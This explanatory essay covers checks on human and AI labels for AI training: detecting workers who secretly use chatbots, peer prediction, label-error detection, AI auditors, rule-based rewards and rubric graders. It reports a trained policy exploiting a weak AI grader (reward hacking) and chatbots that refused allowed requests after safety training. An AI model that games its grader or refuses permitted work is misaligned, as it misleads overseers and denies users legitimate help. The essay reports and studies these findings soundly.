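Labeling software can record how long someone spends on each item and whether they copy text. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes two and a half minutes, so someone who chooses after 20 seconds has almost certainly not read both. Timing logs cost almost nothing, but a labeler can get around them by leaving the page open. Copying is harder to interpret, because a labeler who copies a sentence may be pasting it into a chatbot, or into a search engine to check a fact as the guideline requires. Copy logs also can't detect a labeler who photographs the screen.

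Researchers already use such signals to look for AI use. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Twenty-eight of those 44 cited unusually fast work, and 28 cited an AI-like writing style. Only five used automated detectors.

A second person can also review a labeler's work. This takes almost as long as labeling, so developers usually review only a sample. The reviewer should judge each item before seeing the original label, because people tend to accept an answer they are shown.

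Some of the reviewers on OpenAI projects also look for hidden AI use. The documents that Cox obtained for 404 Media give them these rules:

- Don't use AI detectors such as GPTZero, because they aren't reliable.
- Don't use AI to review work or write feedback, including Grammarly and AI translation.
- Judge the overall pattern, not a single clue.
- Don't tell labelers why you suspect them, because they could then hide the signs.

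Contractors told Cox that the signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work. Honest labelers also show these signs, so the third rule is important. Suppose each sign appears in the work of 60% of AI users and 20% of honest labelers, independently of the others. In a workforce of 1,000 with 100 AI users, accusing everyone who shows at least one sign would catch 94 AI users but also accuse 439 honest labelers. Accusing only those who show all three would catch 22 AI users and accuse 7 honest labelers.

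Even under the strict rule, about a quarter of accused labelers are innocent. The real share could be higher, because the signs probably aren't independent. For example, an experienced labeler with a polished style may both work fast and use a lot of em dashes.

The rule against revealing clues makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for wrongly accused labelers to defend themselves. Someone who finished quickly because they knew the subject can't explain that if nobody tells them speed was the problem. Mercor has stated that it removes confirmed AI users, without saying what counts as confirmation. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected suspected submissions and seven had withheld payment. It would be fairer to watch a suspected labeler do a few new items, or ask them to explain some old ones.

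### Scoring choices without known answers

Writing style can't reveal that a labeler used a chatbot when the label is only a choice between A and B. Comparing labelers' answers doesn't reveal it either, because two people who copy the same chatbot will agree.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this with a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's. The idea is to reward only the agreement that a chatbot's answers can't explain:

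1. The developer asks a chatbot the same questions and groups them by its answer.
2. Within each group, the method takes a question that the labeler answered and picks a colleague who answered it too. The labeler gains a point if they agree.
3. The method then picks a different question from the same group and compares the labeler's original answer with the colleague's answer to this new question. The labeler loses a point if these match.
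4. The labeler's score is the average over many such comparisons, with each group weighted by its size.

The third step removes agreement that comes from habit, such as always choosing A. If there are more than two possible answers, the method first learns from the data which combinations count as agreement.

For example, suppose the chatbot picks A on 100 pairs. Careful labelers all agree with each other, picking A on 70 of them and B on 30. These are the scores when the colleague is careful:

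| Labeler | Matches on the same pair | Matches on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100% | 58% | 0.42 |
| Copies the chatbot | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The careful labeler gets a positive score because the 30 answers on which she differs from the chatbot match her colleagues' answers. The labeler who copies the chatbot agrees with careful colleagues 70% of the time but gets no credit for that agreement.

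The method assumes that questions are similar enough to compare and that human judgment is the standard. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI is much better than people at a task, the method could reward people for making the same mistakes. It is therefore better suited to questions of taste than to math.

It also assumes that a labeler answers each question honestly, copies the chatbot or guesses, but never blends their own opinion with the chatbot's. Finally, it assumes that after accounting for the chatbot's answers, careful labelers' answers still have more in common with each other than a cheater's answers have with anyone else's. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally held in their data when the developer and the cheaters used the same model, but not reliably when they used different ones. A developer who doesn't know which model labelers use can score each labeler against several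 models and keep the lowest score.

To test the method, they replaced some of the labelers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label on nine questions out of ten. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original labeler scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

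| Dataset | Simple agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Peer prediction without chatbot answers | Peer prediction with chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference pairs | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Using the chatbot's answers helped only slightly with comments but a lot with preference pairs. It also made bad results less likely. In the worst tenth of trials on preference pairs, the full method scored 0.77 or less, while peer prediction without the chatbot scored 0.43 or less, which means it ranked cheaters above honest labelers. Older methods did better when few labelers used chatbots or when each used a different model. In most cases, having the chatbot answer half the questions was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction.

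A detection score of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing anyone. If the individual scores of honest labelers and cheaters both follow bell curves of the same width, a cutoff that flags 5% of honest labelers would catch about 43% of cheaters. In a workforce of 900 honest labelers and 100 cheaters, it would flag 45 honest people and about 43 cheaters. The true accuracy may be somewhat better, because some of the original labelers may have been cheating too. But the simulated cheaters copied a model the researchers already knew, which makes them easier to catch than real cheaters.

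Peer prediction also doesn't check whether anyone followed the guideline. If most labelers pick the longer response and the chatbot doesn't, those labelers will agree in ways the chatbot's answers can't explain, and earn high scores. The few who follow the guideline will score badly.

### Finding wrong labels after collection

Once the labels are in, a developer can look for ones that don't fit the rest of the data. The standard method is confident learning, which the program Cleanlab implements. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used it to select suspicious labels for people to check. In outline, it works as follows:

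1. Train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, rotating until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each category, calculate the model's average confidence in that category on the items that labelers put there.
3. Flag an item if the model's confidence in a different category is above that category's average.

Suppose the model gives texts marked "unsafe" an average 80% chance of being unsafe. The check would then flag a text marked "safe" if the model gives it an 85% chance of being unsafe. Using a separate average for each category corrects for a model that is generally less confident about some categories than others.

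Precision, the share of flags that are real errors, can be low. *Wake Vision* (2024), which describes an image dataset for very small devices, reports a hand check of every flag. Only 81 of 632 flags were real errors in one part of the data (13%), and 267 of 1,672 in another (16%). The paper concludes that the method needed too much human checking to use on the much larger training set.

Recall, the share of real errors that the method flags, is harder to measure because someone has to check the unflagged items too. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked all the labels on 400,000 scanned pages sorted into categories such as letters and memos, and found that about 10.5% were wrong. Yet the best published model disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of the test pages. If the test pages have a similar error rate, flagging every disagreement with that model would find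 at most 11% of their errors.

The model evidently learned to reproduce most of the mistakes. Near-duplicates probably helped, since 35% of the test pages have one in the training data. Some of the mistakes may also follow a rule. The original dataset didn't define its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Many of the "errors" may therefore be closer to gaps in the instructions than to labeling mistakes.

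For preference pairs, a developer can flag labels that a reward model disagrees with. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares several ways to do this. One method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself, averages their scores, and flags the pairs where the chosen response scores lower than the rejected one or only slightly higher. Another has six public reward models vote on each pair. The vote is less likely to repeat the dataset's own mistakes because the public models were trained on other data, though they may share biases.

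Yeh and Li's training results suggest that a flag is weak evidence of an error, though they didn't measure precision. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that a majority of the six models rejected raised the trained model's average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing those labels cut it to 3.2. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have raised the reward. Removing data doesn't always help, though. OpenAI's attempts to filter its comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* generally made the reward model less accurate.

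Flags can still help reviewers decide where to look first. When *First-Order In-Context Shapley* audited the HH-RLHF test set, an AI judge rated 31.5% of flagged pairs as faulty, compared with 18.4% of random pairs. If the judge was right, a reviewer would find errors 1.7 times as fast by starting with the flagged pairs as by checking pairs at random.

### AI auditors

Unlike the methods above, which compare labels with patterns in the data, an AI auditor can compare them with the guideline, so it may find a rule that most labelers have broken.

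Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, built an auditor for MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the labels, but the procedure would be the same for human labels. The auditor looked up the official scoring rule, checked that the note contained the necessary facts, and redid the calculation. It could flag a label only if it could explain a medically meaningful problem with it. The team ran the auditor five times on each item and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it.

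Repeated runs remove an auditor's occasional mistakes. If each run independently had a 10% chance of flagging a correct label, at least four of five runs would flag the same correct label only about 0.05% of the time. But an auditor that misreads the scoring rule will probably repeat the error in every run.

A second AI system then calculated the scores again without seeing the original labels. Physicians did the same for 50 items chosen from those where the old and new labels differed most. They agreed with the new label on 74% of these items and the old label on 20%, so replacing all 50 automatically would have corrected 37 labels but made about 10 correct ones wrong. The team estimates that at least 27% of labels in the whole test set were wrong or impossible to calculate.

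Medical scores suit this method because their rules are explicit. When the decision depends more on judgment, an auditor may flag too many items. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of AI models looked for errors in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Measured against the author's own judgments on 500 items, the panel had a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 64.5%. It missed few errors but labeled many acceptable translations as minor errors.

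Precision would be much lower in a dataset with few errors. The author judged 190 of the 500 translations faulty, and the panel's figures imply that it also flagged about a third of the 310 good ones. At the same rates, in 1,000 items with 50 errors, the panel would find 49 of the errors and wrongly flag about 310 good items, so only one flag in seven would be right. Precision might not fall that far, because the 500 items were deliberately chosen to include many difficult cases.

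AI auditors seem particularly useful for finding what labelers missed. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), labelers read over 10,000 texts and marked which of several attributes each speaker had. An expert then reviewed the texts where an AI model disagreed with the labelers. In those texts, labelers were usually right when they marked an attribute, with precision above 90% for eight of nine attributes, but for most attributes they found only about half of the cases. For example, they missed that someone who complains "This doesn't look vegetarian!" is probably vegetarian. Labelers probably missed much less overall, since these figures cover only the disputed texts.

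An auditor can also find labelers who misunderstood the task. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car advertisements, compared 44 labeler accounts with an AI model and, where possible, with other labelers. The original rule flagged an account only if it did poorly on both comparisons, but too few items had labels from more than one labeler for the rule to flag anyone. Manual review of the two accounts that agreed least with the AI confirmed that their labelers had misread the task, for example by matching the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. The two accounts had produced only 30 records, too few for most of the checks above to detect the problem.

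The main risk is that an auditor treats unusual labels as wrong. If most labelers wrongly mark household advice about bleach as unsafe, an auditor with the same bias will flag the few labelers who followed the guideline. If the developer then corrects or dismisses those labelers, the data gets worse while the agreement rate rises. Requiring the auditor to quote the rule that a label breaks would reduce this risk, as would having a person read the flagged labels before anyone changes them.

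### What gets past the checks

| Check | Catches best | Usually misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | Inability, early misreadings | Later carelessness | One test per person |
| Gold items | Carelessness, known misreadings | Instruction gaps, shortcuts that fit the gold answers | 2–10% of the work |
| Attention checks | Not reading | Wrong rules, AI use | Seconds |
| Repeated items | Random answers | Consistent misreadings | About 100 extra labels per person |
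| Overlapping assignments | One person's misreading | Shared misreadings | Extra labels |
| Timing and copy-paste logs | Haste, careless AI use | Slow cheating, a second device | Little, but some false suspicion |
| Second-person review | Visible errors, AI-written text | Misreadings the reviewer shares | Nearly as long as labeling |
| Peer prediction | Copied or random choices | Shared misreadings | Overlap and chatbot answers |
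| Confident learning, reward models | Isolated errors | Errors with a pattern | Checking many false alarms |
| AI auditor | Omissions, breaches of explicit rules | Vague rules, misreadings the AI shares | Checking flags |
| Audit by the guideline's authors | Shared misreadings, instruction gaps | Rare errors | The authors' time |

Most of these checks miss misreadings that labelers share, because the resulting labels look like good data. They are consistent, and a model can predict them well. Gaps in the instructions often lead to disagreement, but an agreement rate doesn't identify the cause, and labelers who all fill a gap in the same way won't disagree.

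An AI model can help find gaps in a labeling guideline because it relies more on the written text than people do. People supplement the rules with training, discussion and unwritten conventions, as *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. The paper proposes having a model label items from the guideline alone and finding the categories it most often confuses. People then decide whether each error came from the rules, the model or the original label. In two projects, revising the faulty rules reduced the errors they had caused. Some revisions helped several models and others only one, so a rule that confuses a model won't necessarily confuse people.

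The people who wrote the guideline know what they meant, so they can recognize a label they didn't intend even when every labeler agrees on it. Two of them should judge each sampled item separately, without seeing the existing label, and then compare answers. If they agree with each other but not with the labeler, the labeler probably broke a rule or the wording was misleading. If they can't agree on what the guideline requires, the guideline has a gap. If they agree that it allows either answer, nothing needs correcting.

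One author's judgment isn't enough to settle close comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons.

The sample must include labels that no other check has flagged. If a shared misreading affects 2% of items, the people who wrote the guideline need to read about 150 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it once. They can find it faster by choosing items that each rule in the guideline applies to. For example, if labelers wrongly reject 30% of the texts that mention bleach, reading ten such texts gives a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake.

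## Does replacing labelers with AI graders remove the problem?

AI graders remove only part of the problem. They don't get tired, and a developer can rerun them whenever a rule changes. But they make their own mistakes, can repeat one misreading across a whole dataset, and can't determine which rule the developer should have written. The best graders tested in 2026 are about as accurate as trained people at checking clearly worded criteria. Even so, a model trained against an AI grader can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes and whatever the criteria leave out.

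### Turning a guideline into yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues tested an alternative to human safety labels called rule-based rewards. Their first chatbot trained on human safety labels refused every allowed request. They had noticed that language models are more accurate when answering one specific question than when rating a response against a whole policy, so they broke an example safety policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or criticizes the user.

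Rules then rank responses by which propositions are true of them. If the model should flatly refuse a request, the ideal response apologizes briefly, states that it can't help and adds nothing else. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response with forbidden content ranks last.

During training, an AI grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. The method also combines these probabilities into five overall grades, such as "ideal". It then adds everything to the score from an ordinary reward model, which learned from human judgments of helpfulness:

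total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. For each pair of responses, they minimized:

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

This reaches zero once the better response is at least one point ahead. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

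Suppose a dangerous answer scores 2 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 1. If forbidden content has a weight of −3 and the grader is 90% sure that the answer contains some, the answer's total falls to −0.7, which ranks it below the refusal. If the grader misreads the answer and is only 20% sure, the total is 1.4 and the dangerous answer scores higher.

### OpenAI's results in 2024

The method needed few human labels. The researchers labeled 518 responses themselves and used them to refine the wording of the grader's questions. On these responses, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the largest was right 94% of the time. The 94% may be slightly too high because the researchers had refined the questions using the same responses. The largest grader was over 99% accurate on insults and threats, but only 83% accurate on whether a response was complete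 and correct.

The table shows how the trained chatbots performed. The F1 score combines the first two columns into one number and is low if either is low. The first three columns come from researchers who didn't know which model had written each response, and the last comes from the AI grader.

| Safety training | No forbidden content | Allowed requests answered | F1, researchers | F1, AI grader |
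|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 92.1 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 94.4 |

The F1 score penalizes refusing a harmless request as much as producing forbidden content, which is why the model trained on human labels scores below the one with no safety training. A developer worried mainly about dangerous answers might prefer the human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, the model trained on human labels produced forbidden content 0.2% of the time, compared with 4% for the rule-based model, according to the AI grader.

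Mu and colleagues acknowledge that using the same grader for training and evaluation is risky. The overlap doesn't seem to explain their result, since the rules' advantage was 5.4 points in the researchers' ratings and only 3.3 in the grader's. But the researchers belonged to the team and knew its policy well, so they may have shared the team's blind spots.

More data doesn't fully explain the advantage of rule-based rewards over human labels. In a test with smaller chatbots, rule-based rewards, which used 518 human-labeled responses, scored 94.1. The full set of human labels scored 85.7, and a subset of 518 scored 81.5. Different people labeled the two sets of 518, so the comparison between them is rough.

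Weaker graders made the chatbot refuse more often. With the smallest grader, the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on allowed requests, but in only 5% on requests that called for a flat refusal. The grader's errors were therefore systematic and pushed the chatbot toward refusing allowed requests.

The system also has to determine which rules apply to a request. OpenAI used automatic labels for this, and human labelers disagreed with 15% of the labels that marked a request as allowed. Where the automatic label was wrong, even a perfect grader would have rewarded the chatbot for answering a request it should have refused.

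Mu and colleagues say the method suits behavior that people can describe in explicit, easily judged rules. It would be harder to apply to something like essay quality, and they kept the human-trained reward model to judge helpfulness.

### How well do AI graders follow longer guidelines?

Developers have since extended this approach to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its Llama 4 Maverick model on rewards from an AI grader, raising its score on a test of following complex instructions by 6.7 points. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) states that rubrics are now standard for training and testing AI agents. Neither paper estimates what share of developers' labels now comes from AI.

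Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as graders on 2,458 decisions about whether a long output met one criterion. The outputs were research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and records of agents writing code, which averaged about 49,000. The best graders scored 94.7% on reports, compared with 94.5% for people, and 89.4% on coding, compared with 90.5% for people. Chance is 50%.

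The human scores, however, partly result from how the answer key was made. Two groups of people labeled everything, and the researchers created the key by settling the groups' disagreements. Because the groups agreed 90.4% of the time, their average accuracy against the key had to be about 95%, even if they shared many mistakes. Peng and colleagues also removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to check, so the test provides little evidence about instruction gaps.

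The graders' two main mistakes were accepting responses that met only part of a criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, based on a real case, a chatbot had hidden instructions not to reveal secrets or mention that rule. It refused to reveal a password-like key but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was about not disclosing the hidden instructions, but the grader passed the response because it had kept the key secret.

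AI graders are also less accurate when developers save money by putting several criteria in one request. On the coding records, every model Peng and colleagues tested this way became less accurate with four or five criteria per request, often by more than 10 points.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on shorter chatbot responses. On its hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and o3 scored 85%. These figures exaggerate how often graders fail in ordinary use, because the set contains only cases on which several AI graders had disagreed. The answer key is also doubtful. Two AI models, one of them o3, wrote the key for these cases, which may help explain o3's high score. People agreed with the key on only 85% of a sample that also included easier cases.

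In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), AI graders also matched human judgments less closely on expert prompts (0.77 on average) than on general ones (0.81), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Small error rates add up when a response has to meet every criterion, as in Meta's benchmark, where each conversation has about six to ten criteria. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, and its errors are independent of each other, a response that meets all eight of its criteria will pass only 66% of the time.

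### Training against a flawed grader

A policy can learn to exploit an AI grader's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI grader. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92%.

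At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

Even without exploitation, many of the new credits would be wrong, because a grader that makes random mistakes will sometimes reject a criterion at one check and accept it at the next. But random mistakes wouldn't make the share of wrong credits rise during training. The weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted partly met criteria, treated implied content as stated, and gave credit for merely being on topic.

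A better grader doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the panel preferred its responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

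About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. This is an instruction gap, because a grader could apply such a rubric perfectly and still reward long, inaccurate answers. Meta added extra criteria to discourage this kind of exploitation, but it's difficult to list every way an answer can go wrong.

The evidence is limited because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, and the panel's preferences without a rubric are also AI judgments. But the two sets of preferences conflict so strongly that a developer who measured only the rubric score would be badly misled.

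### Combining human and AI labels

Liu and colleagues used human and AI labels together in two stages to cut the preference data for Skywork-Reward-V2, their family of reward models, from 40 million pairs to 26 million.

In the first stage, people labeled a small "gold" set and AI models labeled a larger "silver" set, about a million pairs in total over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. It then looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong, and sent them to the AI labelers along with similar human-labeled examples. In the second stage, AI models and reward models from the first stage checked the remaining pairs without new human labels.

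In an experiment on the first round, filtering new pairs with AI labels alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding similar human-labeled examples to the AI models' instructions raised it by another 0.9 points. Filtering with human labels raised it to 2.3 points above the starting model's, so a small amount of careful human work helped more than AI labeling alone.

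The human and AI work overlapped. An AI model wrote the guideline for each item, and people then edited and verified the guidelines for the gold set. People could also consult chatbots, but the rules forbade relying on them entirely.

In the second stage, the team automatically kept the existing label on any pair where the current reward model agreed with it. This saves a lot of work, but it also keeps any wrong label that the reward model agrees with. Good benchmark scores don't rule out such shared mistakes, since one of the finished models agreed with an unusually large share of the wrong labels that Land and Bikel found in benchmarks.

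### People reviewing AI suggestions

A cheaper option is to have an AI model suggest each label and a person approve or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who matched excerpts from community conversations to a list of themes. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text with a disclosure that they came from AI, or as labels already highlighted. Five people labeled each excerpt.

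Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87%. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 28–38%. Measured by agreement rate, this would look like better labeling, but the workers were no longer judging independently.

The suggestions also changed the results. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions. They were no faster, but they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

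GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when the researchers used the unassisted labels as the answer key and 0.79 when they used the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's own labels hadn't changed. The themes are subjective, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse, but it does show that a developer shouldn't test a model against labels the model helped to write.

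*Bias in the Loop* used a task with right answers. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

Participants were right about two-thirds of the time, but rejecting every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's rules, even though the rules were on every screen. The study used so few tables that these figures depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Still, they suggest that reviewers may miss the errors that matter most for following a guideline.

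Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. People who were skeptical of AI missed fewer errors than people who liked it. Whether the first three suggestions were right made no difference.

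### Consistency and the choice of rule

The strongest argument for AI graders is that they apply a rule consistently and can apply a new one immediately. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdict on 97% of criteria across eight runs. When OpenAI added rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the resulting chatbot's F1 score rose from 87.7 to 94.2, without anyone relabeling the old data.

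But an AI grader can be consistently wrong. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote of several answers from one model helped up to about three to five votes. More votes changed little because the model made the remaining errors every time. An AI grader may also misread an ambiguous sentence the same way every time. A large group of human labelers will usually misread it in several different ways, and their disagreement gives the developer a chance to notice the problem.

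Using several different models as graders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes. On the research reports, the errors of three leading graders overlapped by only 16% on average, but the overlap would have been about 4% if their mistakes were independent. The 4% figure assumes that "overlap" means the share of two models' combined errors that both models made.

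AI graders also depend on human labels. Meta trained its grader on expert judgments because a standard model didn't work as well, and OpenAI adjusted its grader's questions until the answers matched its researchers' labels. If the experts or researchers misread the policy, the grader will tend to repeat their misreading, and a test against their labels will still show high accuracy.

AI can also write the criteria, but they often differ from an expert's. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the best AI-written rubrics had F1 scores, out of 100, of 32 for chat and 46 for instruction following when compared with expert rubrics. Some of the unmatched criteria may still be reasonable, since two experts might also write different lists.

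The choice of rule still matters when an AI grader enforces it. In conversations about self-harm, some labelers had favored responses with a US hotline number. OpenAI's rules for these conversations prefer responses that don't provide any resources, such as web links. An AI grader can apply that preference to every response, which would stop the chatbot from learning to give everyone a US number. But it would presumably also mark down a response that gave the right number for the user's country, and only OpenAI can decide whether it intended that.
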